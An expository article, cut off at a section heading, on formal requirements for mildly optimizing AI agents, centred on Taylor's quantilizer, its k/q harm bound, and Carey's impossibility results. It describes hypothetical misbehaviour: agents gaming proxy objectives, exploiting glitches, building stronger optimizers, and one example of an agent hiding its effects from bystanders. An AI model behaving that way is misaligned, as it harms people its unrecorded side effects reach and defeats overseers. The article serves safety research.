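# Formal Requirements for a Mildly Optimizing Agent

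## What is a mildly optimizing agent, and what has been asked of one?

A mildly optimizing agent, sometimes called a soft optimizer, achieves its goal well enough and then stops, without pushing its score as high as it will go. The concept comes from AI safety research, and much of the early work on it took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2015 and 2016. Researchers are interested in such agents because designers seldom manage to write down everything they care about, and an agent that works very hard on an incomplete description of a goal tends to find solutions that fit the description but that the designers would strongly object to. Limiting how hard the agent optimizes might make it safer even when the description contains mistakes.

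Decision theory has an exact definition of an agent that does as well as possible, but no equally settled definition of an agent that does well without trying to do better. The obvious candidates for such a definition do not work.

### Painting one car pink

The standard theory starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent is usually unsure what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility. A maximizer is an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

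This definition only makes sense relative to a particular utility function. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs: Informal introduction* (2024), from a project on agents that do not maximize, points out that for any behavior, one can invent a utility function afterwards that the behavior maximizes. Its glossary therefore uses "maximize" only for an agent that takes a function it already has and searches for the action with the highest predicted value. On that reading, mildness depends on how an agent decides, and observing its behavior may not be enough to show whether it is mild.

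Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, uses the example of an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. A person with this job would paint a car, check it and go home. Suppose the designers want the same from their system, so they cap its utility, giving it 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car would add no utility, so the agent seems to have no reason to continue after the first.

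With only two possible utilities, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that at least one car ends up pink. No real plan makes that probability exactly 1, because the paint might peel or the agent's camera might be faulty. A maximizer will therefore choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance, however much paint and electricity it uses or disruption it causes, because none of those things appear in its utility function.

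Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to paint a car pink succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After n attempts, the chance of at least one pink car is 1 − 0.1ⁿ, which gives 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 for the first four attempts. This chance keeps rising but never reaches 1, so another attempt always improves it. Yudkowsky makes the general point that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more unit of energy, the agent will use all the energy it can get. Capping the utility therefore doesn't limit how much effort the agent will put into making success slightly more likely.

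*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with paperclips. An agent told to make only 1,000 of them may use every resource and trick it has to make sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors were working.

Penalizing the agent for the resources it uses would limit its effort, but it would still be a maximizer. In the example above, a penalty of 0.01 per attempt would stop it after two cars, since the third attempt adds only 0.009 to the chance of success. The agent would then be maximizing success probability minus penalties, and it would look just as hard for resources that the penalties don't cover. Penalties on side effects, called impact measures, have the same weakness. Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent under such a penalty that devotes everything it has to keeping bystanders from noticing it. For this reason,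 they treat low impact and mild optimization as separate research problems, though the two should help each other, since a slightly flawed impact measure is more likely to hold up if the agent is not searching hard for ways around it.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s for choosing an option that meets a preset standard. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold θ. If θ = 0.95 in the pink-car case, two attempts at painting are enough (they give a 0.99 chance of success), and the agent does not have to make a third.

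The main trouble with satisficing is that it still permits extreme plans, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears a threshold of 0.95. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing agents in 2014, and Taylor and colleagues respond with the example of an agent that must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips. If the first strategy it considers is to make as many paperclips as physically possible, that strategy probably passes, and the agent carries it out. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw. Satisficing would work well if agents always considered easy strategies before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that they do.

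A second complaint is that a satisficer can be wasteful. The Arbital wiki entry *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)* describes a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 that has found a policy worth 0.98. The agent may just as well randomize between that policy and a worthless one, as long as the average value stays at or above the threshold. It could therefore pick the worthless policy about 3% of the time (1 − 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.031). A satisficer might also approve of replacing itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would presumably meet the threshold too.

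### Two statements of the problem

In the best-known short statement of the problem, Taylor and colleagues asked for formal models of AI systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder". Such a system would spend enough resources to achieve its goals pretty well with pretty high probability, and its plans would be clever but not as clever as possible.

Taylor and colleagues noted that many AI systems of the time were mild optimizers only because they lacked the capability to be anything else. Programmers also deliberately restrain systems, such as by stopping a learning algorithm early so that it does not fit its training data too closely, or by limiting how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search so that people enjoy playing against it. These handicaps are imposed from outside and become harder to rely on as systems improve. Taylor and colleagues hoped instead to make mildness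 part of the goal. They suggested penalizing displays of high intelligence in a way that makes the system finish quickly and waste little, rather than just act stupidly. They also suggested a set of Atari-like games with glitches, where researchers could compare methods for getting a high score without exploiting the glitches.

Yudkowsky's version, the "other-izer" problem, is about the decision rule. Arbital considers three existing rules and finds problems with each. Maximizing is unrealistic because an agent with limited computing power cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action. Satisficing has the faults above. A meliorizing agent keeps its current policy and switches only to one with higher expected utility, but it may conclude that becoming a maximizer meets that condition. The open problem is to find another "-izer" that makes sense for an agent with limited resources,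 that would be acceptable in an AI system built for bounded tasks, and that the agent would still approve of when it had the chance to rewrite its own code.

The two formulations overlap but may not have the same solution. A rule could avoid the extremes but not tend to persist once the agent can modify itself, or it could be feasible to compute and persist very well but optimize much too hard. Much of the difficulty comes from wanting one rule that satisfies both formulations.

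### The quantities involved

To specify precisely what a mild optimizer should do, we first need a way to represent what its designers left out of its utility function. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015), which announced a paper by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its utility function counts the money but not the crash, which matters a great deal to everyone else.

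Let A be the set of actions open to the agent. (Where an agent makes many decisions in a row, A can contain whole policies, meaning complete plans for how to act in every situation.) Four quantities then describe the problem:

- The proxy utility U is the score that the designers give the agent, and U(a) is its expected value if the agent takes action a.
- The hidden cost c(a) is the harm from action a that U does not record. It is never negative, the agent does not know it, and what the designers really want is a high value of U − c.
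- The reference policy γ is a probability distribution over A that the designers trust, for example the probabilities with which a human would take each action.
- The reference cost k is an upper limit on the expected hidden cost of following the reference policy. In symbols, E_γ[c] ≤ k, where E_γ means the average over actions drawn from γ.

The agent can use U, γ and k to choose a distribution π over actions. The distribution may put all its weight on one action or spread it over several, and its expected hidden cost is E_π[c].

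The reason to expect a small k is that people's conduct usually reflects more of their values than their instructions do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that a good teacher may leave something out of the explicit goal, provided the teacher's demonstrations make up for it. For example, a painter might never think to mention that the fire exit has to stay clear, yet never block it in years of work.

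A small k limits the average hidden cost of the painter's habits, but only loosely limits the hidden cost of any one rare action. Suppose the painter uses a brush with probability 0.6, uses a spray gun with probability 0.399, and does something peculiar, such as commissioning an automated paint plant, with probability 0.001. If k is 0.01, the plant could have a hidden cost of 10, a thousand times the reference cost, and the average could still be 0.01, because 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the plant also has the highest chance of producing a pink car, a maximizer will choose it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly be fine, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad ones.

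Researchers do not share a notation. For example, U stands for the proxy in Carey's paper but for the true goal in *Embedded Agency*, which also uses c for a limit on average error.

| Quantity | Symbol | *Embedded Agency* | Carey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy utility | U | V | U, "explicit reward" |
| What the designers want | U − c | U | U + I |
| Hidden cost | c | V − U | −I, where I is the "implicit reward" |
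| Reference policy | γ | P | D |
| Reference cost | k | c | k |

### Five requirements

Researchers have usually proposed requirements for a mild optimizer one or two at a time. The five below come from several texts, none of which states them all.

1. Bounded expected harm: the agent's expected hidden cost must stay within a fixed multiple B of the reference policy's, so that E_π[c] ≤ B · E_γ[c] for every possible c, which is the kind of guarantee that MIRI reports from Taylor's paper.
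2. Usefulness: the agent must earn more expected proxy utility than the reference policy, E_π[U] > E_γ[U], in line with MIRI's hope for something more useful than a digitized human.
3. No incentive to create stronger optimizers: the agent's decision rule must give it no reason to build, recruit or become something that optimizes harder than it does, a danger that Taylor and colleagues connect with self-modification and with outsourcing computation to the outside world.
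4. Reflective consistency: the agent's decision rule must approve of the agent continuing to use that rule, which is the least that Arbital will accept from an other-izer.
5. Robustness to unknown costs: the agent's true performance, E_π[U − c], must stay above a guaranteed floor for every hidden cost that satisfies E_γ[c] ≤ k, as in what Carey calls a robust reward problem.

The first and fifth requirements are related. The first concerns only harm and compares the agent with the reference policy, while the fifth weighs the harm against what the agent achieves. Meeting the first guarantees a minimum level of performance, because the agent's expected hidden cost is at most Bk, and so E_π[U − c] ≥ E_π[U] − Bk. That minimum may be very low, though. If B is 100 and k is 0.01, then Bk is 1, which in the pink-car case cancels everything the agent could gain.

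The usefulness requirement makes the problem hard. Without it, the designers could have the agent copy the reference policy exactly, which meets the first requirement with B = 1. Usefulness can be read as a relative or an absolute standard. Beating the reference policy is a relative standard, and a low one if the human in question nearly always fails at the task. Taylor and colleagues' phrase about achieving goals "pretty well" suggests an absolute standard, such as a 0.95 chance of a pink car. An agent could easily meet the relative standard and miss the absolute one.

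The quantilizer is the best-known attempt to satisfy several of these requirements together. It is an agent that samples from the best-scoring part of the reference policy. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Yudkowsky makes two further requests. The first is a stable mildness parameter, an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes that stays where the designers put it when the agent rewrites itself or builds a successor. The second is a rule that suits an agent with limited computing power. This is a serious constraint when the options are whole policies. An agent with 10 possible actions in each of 20 situations has 10²⁰ deterministic policies to choose from, and each extra situation multiplies that number by ten. SatisfIA objects to naive quantilization over full policies for this reason and prefers methods that decide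 one step at a time, calculating the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it.

### Which of these are mathematics yet

Bounded harm and robustness to unknown costs are already mathematical statements. Given U, γ and k, one can check whether a proposed π satisfies them and ask which π does best. Usefulness is almost as precise. It needs only a decision about how large an improvement counts, and Carey's approach avoids that decision by looking for the agent with the highest guaranteed minimum. A mildness parameter is easy to write down as a number, but its stability depends on how the agent treats its own decision rule. The request about computing power would become exact once someone set a limit.

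A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would accept the same rule when offered a menu of rules to use in future. Reflective stability is a stronger property, which requires that the agent would accept only that rule. Satisficing is reflectively consistent whenever the agent expects that continuing to satisfice will reach its threshold. *Reflective stability*, a short reference entry on LessWrong, uses satisficing as the standard example of a consistent rule.

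The word "expects" creates a difficulty, because to evaluate its own future decisions an agent has to reason about a later self that may know more and think better than it does now. Classical decision theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and can therefore predict its later choices exactly. *Embedded Agency* reports that results without that assumption cover only limited decision procedures, including satisficers. Agents that choose at random give each option a probability instead of sorting the options into accepted and rejected, so someone also has to decide what probability counts as approval.

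The requirement about stronger optimizers is the least formal of the five. Applying it requires measuring how strongly something optimizes, and in 2016 Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear how to do this. They mentioned some candidates, including a score for general intelligence across many environments and a measure of how much influence an agent has over its own future observations, but knew of nobody who had used one to restrain an agent. Eight years later, the SatisfIA project considered a rule against causing other agents to maximize but left it out of scope.

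Ordinary cases show why a definition is hard to find. An agent that builds a superhuman planner to get its car painted has clearly broken the rule, but nobody would object if it installed a thermostat in the paint shop, even though a thermostat also forces part of the world toward a target. Between the two are scheduling programs, hired contractors and search routines that return the highest-ranked answer because that was as easy to program as returning a merely good one.

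## How can expected harm be bounded when the costs are unknown?

The designers of a mild optimizer assume only that the reference policy γ has an expected hidden cost of at most k. Any limit on the agent's expected cost must therefore hold for every cost function that fits this assumption. One way to find such a limit is to imagine an opponent who chooses the cost function that is worst for the agent among those the assumption allows.

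### A game against the worst case

In this game, the agent first picks a distribution π over a finite set of actions. An adversary who knows π then picks a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 for each action, subject to E_γ[c] ≤ k, to maximize the agent's expected cost E_π[c]. The argument does not assume that a real adversary exists, because any upper bound on E_π[c] that holds against this one also holds for the true costs, provided they meet the same constraints.

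The condition acts as a budget of k, and assigning a cost of x to action a uses up γ(a) · x of it. In the earlier painter example with k = 0.01, an adversary that uses the whole budget on one action can assign a cost of 10 to the automated paint plant (probability 0.001), but only about 0.025 to the spray gun (0.399) or 0.017 to the brush (0.6).

Suppose the agent uses the brush half the time and the spray gun half the time. If the adversary spends its whole budget on the brush, the agent's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.0083. If it spends everything on the spray gun, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.0251 ≈ 0.0125. Splitting the budget between them gives a cost in between. The adversary picks the spray gun because its probability ratio π(a)/γ(a) is the highest, at 0.5/0.399 ≈ 1.25, compared with 0.83 for the brush.

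The same reasoning works for any π. Let R be the largest probability ratio among the actions that π might take, and assume for now that γ gives each of those actions some probability. The worst expected hidden cost is then exactly kR, which follows from two observations:

- No permitted cost function can exceed kR. Costs are never negative and π(a) ≤ R · γ(a) for every action, so E_π[c] = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ R · Σ γ(a)c(a) = R · E_γ[c] ≤ kR.
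- At least one permitted cost function reaches kR. Let a* be an action with ratio R, give it a cost of k/γ(a*), and give every other action a cost of 0. The reference policy's expected cost is then exactly k, and the agent's is π(a*) · k/γ(a*) = kR.

If π sometimes takes an action a that γ never takes, the agent's expected cost has no upper bound. The adversary can assign a cost of M to a without using any of its budget, so the agent's expected cost is at least π(a) · M, where M can be as large as the adversary likes. Even if the designers know that the painter's habits are safe on average, they can't infer whether an action the painter never takes is safe.

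This result also implies that an agent meets the first of the five requirements, that E_π[c] ≤ B · E_γ[c] for every possible c, exactly when R ≤ B. Designers can therefore check the requirement for infinitely many cost functions by computing just one ratio for each action.

R is at least 1, because the probabilities in π and in γ both add up to 1, and it equals 1 only when the agent copies the reference policy γ exactly. Any departure from γ therefore weakens the guarantee, though perhaps only slightly.

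Information theorists call the logarithm of R the Rényi divergence of order infinity. They more often measure the difference between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the agent's choices. Keeping that average small doesn't keep R small. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in a billion times, while the agent takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.15, but R is ten million.

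An agent that always takes the same action a has a ratio of 1/γ(a), which is large unless a is common under the reference policy. Carey points out that this affects even algorithms that include an imitation score, if they choose the single action with the best weighted sum of that score and an optimization score. When the actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a steering wheel, each exact angle typically has probability zero under γ, and choosing any one of them has an unlimited worst-case cost.

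### Taylor's quantilizer

Since R determines the worst-case harm, the designers can limit R and look for the distribution that gives the most proxy utility within that limit. Jessica Taylor identified this distribution in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. Her agent samples only from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy.

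To state this exactly, list the actions from the highest proxy utility to the lowest, and let G(a) be the total reference probability of the actions listed above a. For a chosen q greater than 0 and at most 1, a q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

- γ(a)/q if a lies entirely within the top fraction, so that G(a) + γ(a) ≤ q;
- (q − G(a))/q if a straddles the threshold, so that G(a) < q < G(a) + γ(a);
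- 0 if G(a) ≥ q.

The middle case is needed because the threshold may fall partway through a single action's probability. The quantilizer then uses only the part of that probability needed to reach the threshold.

Suppose the paint plant produces a pink car with probability 0.9999, the spray gun with probability 0.99 and the brush with probability 0.95. A 0.1-quantilizer starts with the plant, which takes up 0.001 of the available 0.1. The spray gun has a reference probability of 0.399, so it takes up the remaining 0.099 and leaves nothing for the brush. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 1% chance of commissioning the plant and a 99% chance of using the spray gun.

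Carey, following Taylor, allows actions with the same score to be listed in any order. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, instead divide the probability left at the threshold among the tied actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. Both conventions give the same expected proxy utility and keep every probability ratio at or below 1/q.

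At q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference policy γ itself. As q shrinks toward 0, it ends up always choosing the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under γ. In the painter's case this happens once q falls to 0.001, the plant's probability under γ. Even then, unlike an unrestricted maximizer, it never chooses an action that has zero probability under γ, however high the score.

### The cost bound and why no rule does better

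Taylor's bound on expected cost follows from the definition. Actions entirely inside the top fraction have a probability ratio of 1/q. At the threshold, q − G(a) is smaller than γ(a), so the ratio is below 1/q. For all remaining actions it is 0. Hence R ≤ 1/q, and the expected hidden cost is at most k/q. In MIRI's examples, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference policy, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that.

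The limit on expected harm is sometimes lower than k/q. If the best-scoring action has a reference probability of 0.6, a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses it, which makes the action only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as likely as under the reference distribution, rather than 10 times. The agent therefore adds little risk when the action it favors is one people commonly take anyway.

Her other result is that no distribution with probability ratios of at most 1/q has higher expected proxy utility than the q-quantilizer. To prove it, let π_q be the quantilizer, let π be any other distribution within the same limit, and let t be the proxy utility of the lowest-scoring action that π_q might take. Because the probabilities in both distributions add up to 1, subtracting t from every score doesn't change the difference between their averages:

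E_πq[U] − E_π[U] = Σ (π_q(a) − π(a)) · (U(a) − t).

No term in this sum is negative. An action that scores above t has the largest probability the limit allows under π_q, so both brackets are at least 0. An action that scores below t has probability 0 under π_q, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least 0. Actions that score exactly t contribute 0. The quantilizer's expected proxy utility is therefore at least as high as π's.

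Comparing the quantilizer with a simpler rule shows how much utility this optimality can add. Under the simpler rule, an agent draws ten actions independently from γ and takes the best of them. It can only take action a if a was among the ten draws, so it takes a with probability at most 10 · γ(a), the same limit as for a 0.1-quantilizer. If scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 10/11 ≈ 0.91, while the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95. Both have the same worst-case cost of 10k, so the ten-draw rule gives up some utility for no extra protection. It is easy to run, though, because it needs only samples from γ and a way to score them.

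The mathematics behind this result is well established outside AI. Financial risk managers use conditional value at risk, the average loss over a worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that it equals the highest average loss possible when the original probabilities are reweighted, with a cap on how much any of them can grow. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes the cap as a factor of at most 1/α, where α is the worst fraction being averaged. Replacing losses with proxy utility and α with q turns this into Taylor's problem, and the quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the average score over the top fraction q of the reference policy.

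The two fields use the same reweighting for opposite purposes. A risk manager assumes the least favorable weights, while a quantilizer chooses weights in order to score well. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (2026) gives the pessimistic version for a finite list of outcomes as the lowest average payoff over all weights that add up to 1, where no weight exceeds the outcome's original probability divided by α.

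Ang and colleagues' proof also provides a quick check on any proposed agent. Pick any number β. Every distribution within the ratio limit must satisfy

E_π[U] ≤ β + (1/q) · E_γ[max(U − β, 0)].

When β is the score at the threshold, the right-hand side equals the quantilizer's average score. In the painter's case with q = 0.1, the spray gun is at the threshold, so β = 0.99. The formula gives 0.99 + 10 × 0.001 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.9901, which matches the quantilizer's average of 0.01 × 0.9999 + 0.99 × 0.99.

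### A guaranteed minimum of true utility

The argument so far bounds harm first and considers usefulness afterwards. Taylor also offered a second reading, in which the agent aims for true utility from the start. It treats the proxy U as an estimate of the true utility V. The designers believe that this estimate is accurate on average for actions drawn from γ, so that E_γ[|U − V|] ≤ k. The agent then picks the distribution with the highest worst-case expected V, taken over every V that satisfies this condition.

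The condition allows errors in both directions, but an adversary will only use one of them. Making V higher than U on some action would use up the error budget and help the agent. The worst case therefore always has V ≤ U, and the gap U − V is the same non-negative hidden cost as before. (If pleasant surprises could offset unpleasant ones in the average, instead of using up the budget, this argument would fail.)

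An agent with distribution π can then guarantee a true utility of E_π[U] − kR, its expected score minus its worst-case cost. A quantilizer with q = 1/R has an expected score at least as high, by the optimality proof, and its worst-case cost is no higher. So for every agent, there is a quantilizer with a guarantee at least as good. Carey restates Taylor's theorem from the adversary's side. If π takes only actions that γ might take, some permitted hidden cost lowers its true performance to the corresponding quantilizer's guaranteed minimum or below.

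In the painter's case, an agent that copies the painter has an expected score of about 0.966 and a worst-case cost of 0.01, so it guarantees a net score of 0.956. A 0.4-quantilizer never uses the brush and uses the spray gun 99.75% of the time. Its expected score is 0.990 and its worst-case cost is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so it guarantees 0.965. A maximizer always commissions the plant and can guarantee only 0.9999 − 10, or about −9.

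Taylor's version also lets the agent decline to act, which has a utility of 0. A quantilizer should therefore act only if the best minimum utility it can guarantee is positive. Otherwise it does nothing, which is sensible as long as doing nothing is harmless.

### Why picking at random helps

The safest way to pursue a goal here involves a random choice, because the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. If the agent spreads its choice over 100 actions, the adversary must either spread the costs thinly or concentrate them on one action that the agent will probably not take. In ordinary decision theory, by contrast, randomizing never beats picking the best option, because the average of several scores cannot exceed the highest.

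It therefore matters whether the adversary assigns costs before or after the agent draws its action. If the adversary could wait for the draw, it could put the whole budget on whichever action came up. An agent that copied a reference policy with 1,000 actions would then face an expected cost of 1,000k, and always taking the most common action would be safer. The designers can usually ignore this possibility, because the harm from an action, such as building a paint plant that pollutes a river, doesn't usually depend on how the agent chose that action.

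Now suppose the adversary has to commit to its costs before the agent chooses a distribution. Its best plan is to cut all the highest scores down to a common level β, giving each action a cost of max(U(a) − β, 0) and setting β so that this uses the whole budget. For the painter, β comes out at about 0.965. The plant gets a cost of 0.035, the spray gun gets 0.025 and the brush gets nothing. No agent can then have a true utility above 0.965, whatever it does. The 0.4-quantilizer guarantees the same 0.965 when the adversary moves second, so no agent of any kind has a better guarantee in this case. (The best q is the reference probability of scoring above β, though designers rarely know k well enough to calculate it.)

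*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. Its agent moves among states that each display a reward, and some of these rewards are false. The paper assumes a limit on the number of states with false rewards, whereas Taylor assumes a limit on an average cost. In the simplest setting, the agent can stay in any state it chooses, so it picks one at random from those that display a reward of at least δ.

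Suppose there are 10,000 states, of which at most 100 are false, and the displayed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the agent picks at random from the roughly 1,000 states whose displayed reward is at least 0.9. In the worst case, these include all 100 false states, each with a true reward of 0, and the other 900 are worth only 0.9 each. The agent's expected true reward is still 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximizer goes to the state with the highest displayed reward, which may be false, so its guaranteed true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues calculate the best cutoff as 1 minus the square root of the share of false states, which here is 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. If false states could outnumber the high-reward ones, the random choice would also have a guaranteed reward of 0.

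Quantilization has been connected to Goodhart's law, the observation that most measures of success stop being good measures once people use them as targets. On this view, a displayed reward is informative about typical states but becomes less informative the harder an agent searches for high values.

### A thousand actions, one of them harmful

A simple example reaches the bound k/q exactly. Suppose the reference policy chooses among 1,000 actions with equal probability, and all of them have different scores. The highest-scoring action has a hidden cost of 10, and the others have none. The reference policy takes the harmful action with probability 0.001, so k = 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

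A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 actions. The harmful one is among them, so the agent takes it with probability 0.01 and incurs an expected cost of 0.1. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the best ten, and a maximizer always takes the harmful action.

| Agent | Actions it chooses among | Chance of the harmful action | Expected hidden cost | Bound k/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
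| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximizer (q = 0.001) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The expected cost equals the bound in every row. No cleverer proof could therefore lower k/q without assuming more about the costs.

In this example only the highest-scoring action is harmful, which is the worst case. If the 50th-best action had the cost of 10 instead, the 0.1-quantilizer would still have an expected cost of 0.1, but the 0.01-quantilizer and the maximizer would never take that action and would have no hidden cost. If instead each of the best 100 actions had a cost of 0.1, k would again be 0.01, but the expected cost would be 0.1 for both quantilizers and for the maximizer. Optimizing harder is dangerous when harm is increasingly concentrated toward the top of the ranking.

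### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average cost but not how bad a single outcome can be. In the example, the 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of 0.1 because it incurs no cost 99% of the time and a cost of 10 the other 1%, which is the same cost the maximizer causes. If 100 such agents each made one independent choice, there would be a 63% chance that at least one took the harmful action.

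Designers can use the result to bound the probability of a catastrophe by giving every action in some catastrophic set a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. The expected cost is then the probability of a catastrophe, so a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take a catastrophic action. MIRI's example is an AI system told to cure cancer that considers reducing cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If a human would do this with a probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer would do it with a probability of at most one in ten million. That bound is reassuring for one decision, but it is a hundred times the human's probability, and even a tiny probability may be too high if the catastrophe is large enough.

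The guarantee is also only relative to the reference policy. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 0.1, but a more dangerous reference policy with k = 5 would allow an expected cost of up to 50 at the same q. The theorem holds in both cases and does not help the designers find a γ with a small k.

It also doesn't give them the value of k. Rare actions can account for nearly all of the reference policy's expected cost, and observers are least likely to see these actions. Someone who watched the painter do 1,000 independent jobs would have a 37% chance of never seeing the paint plant (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If they didn't see it, they might conclude that the painter's habits have no hidden cost, when the true average hidden cost is 0.01, all of it from the plant.

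The proofs apply to an agent that samples from exactly the right distribution. Carey notes that a practical system has only samples from the reference policy and can only approximate the quantilizer's distribution, so its performance may fall below the guarantee. Small errors can greatly increase the worst-case cost because the bound depends on the largest ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the reference policy's. Suppose an approximation samples correctly 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action that the reference policy would take once in a million times. The probability ratio for that action is 10,000, so the worst-case expected cost is at least 10,000k, whatever value of q the designers chose.

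## What must be assumed about the unknown costs?

The bound of k/q depends on two assumptions: the hidden cost c averages at most k under the reference policy, and c is never negative. The second assumption is strong because it rules out unrecorded benefits. A painter using a brush might notice rust on the car and tell the owner, and a proxy utility that counts only pink cars leaves out this benefit just as it leaves out the cost of a blocked fire exit. Carey allows c to be negative, to represent benefits too, and asks which policy then has the best guarantee.

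### Limits on benefits or on losses

Carey's robust reward problem is the earlier game against an adversary, except that the designers also specify a set of hidden costs they consider possible. The best policy depends on which extremes the set allows.

Suppose that losses can be arbitrarily large but no action has an unrecorded benefit greater than b, so that c(a) ≥ −b. Adding b to every cost makes them all non-negative and raises their average under γ to at most k + b. The argument for non-negative costs then gives E_π[c + b] ≤ R(k + b), where R is the largest probability ratio, and subtracting b leaves

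E_π[c] ≤ kR + (R − 1)b.

The adversary can reach this limit by giving every action the full benefit b, except one with the largest ratio, which gets all the harm that those benefits allow. The limit depends on π only through R, and a quantilizer has the highest score for any given R, so some quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any policy.

That quantilizer may be the one with q = 1, which copies the reference policy. In the painter example with k = 0.01, the 0.4-quantilizer guaranteed 0.965 and copying the painter guaranteed 0.956. If b is more than about 0.006, copying has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with any smaller q. A benefit of 0.006 is very small compared with the value of a pink car, which is 1. Quantilizing is sensitive to b because it makes low-scoring actions rarer, and those may be the ones with unrecorded benefits.

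Now suppose instead that benefits can be arbitrarily large but no action costs more than L, where L is greater than k. What matters here is the smallest probability ratio, λ, among the actions that γ might take. Any π can be written as a mixture λγ + (1 − λ)π′, where π′ never takes the action with the smallest ratio. The γ part of the mixture has an average cost of at most k and the rest has a cost of at most L, so

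E_π[c] ≤ λk + (1 − λ)L.

The adversary can reach this limit too, by charging L for every action except the one with the smallest ratio, and giving that one a benefit large enough to bring the average under γ down to k. The agent's guarantee is then a weighted average of E_γ[U] − k and E_π′[U] − L. The first of these is what exact imitation guarantees, and the second is no more than a maximizer guarantees. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its parts, so the best policy is either to imitate or to maximize. (Carey states the theorem more strongly, as if no policy could beat either guarantee, but the proof supports only this version.)

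For the painter, maximizing raises the score by only 0.034 over copying, so maximizing has the better guarantee only if L is below about 0.044. The paint plant could cost 10, so the agent should copy here. If the designers know that every cost lies between 0 and L, they can use the smaller of kR and L.

### Unlimited effects in both directions

If neither benefits nor losses have a limit, the only policy with any guarantee is exact imitation. Carey's proof is short. Let π be any policy other than γ. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so π must take some action a₊ more often than γ does and some other action a₋ less often. Choose any positive number m and set

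- c(a₊) = m/γ(a₊),
- c(a₋) = −m/γ(a₋),
- c(a) = 0 for every other action.

The average cost under γ is m − m = 0, so the adversary may use this function whatever the value of k. The agent's expected cost is

E_π[c] = m · (π(a₊)/γ(a₊) − π(a₋)/γ(a₋)).

The first ratio is greater than 1 and the second is less than 1, so the bracket is positive, and the cost grows without limit as m grows. (If γ never takes a₊, the adversary can simply give a₊ any cost it likes, as before.)

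Even a tiny departure from γ can produce a large average hidden cost. Suppose the agent uses the spray gun with probability 0.4 instead of 0.399 and the brush with probability 0.599 instead of 0.6. With m = 1,000, the spray gun has a hidden cost of about 2,506 and the brush has a hidden benefit of about 1,667. The painter's average hidden cost is 0, while the agent's is about 4.2, which is more than the whole job is worth.

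This is an impossibility result for mild optimization. An agent can be more useful than γ only by departing from it, but here only γ has a guaranteed minimum true performance. Therefore, no agent can be both useful and robust to unknown costs.

How much this matters depends on the task. In a paint shop, most of what people value about the work is the painted car, so a small limit on unrecorded benefits is plausible. Such a limit is much harder to defend for an agent that runs a company or advises a government, because its decisions have long chains of side effects that could turn out very well or very badly. Carey's theorem is also about the worst case, and its proof uses a peculiar cost function in which an enormous cost and an enormous benefit cancel exactly in the painter's average. Designers who know roughly how large hidden effects usually are can rule out such a function.

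### Knowing how widely the costs vary

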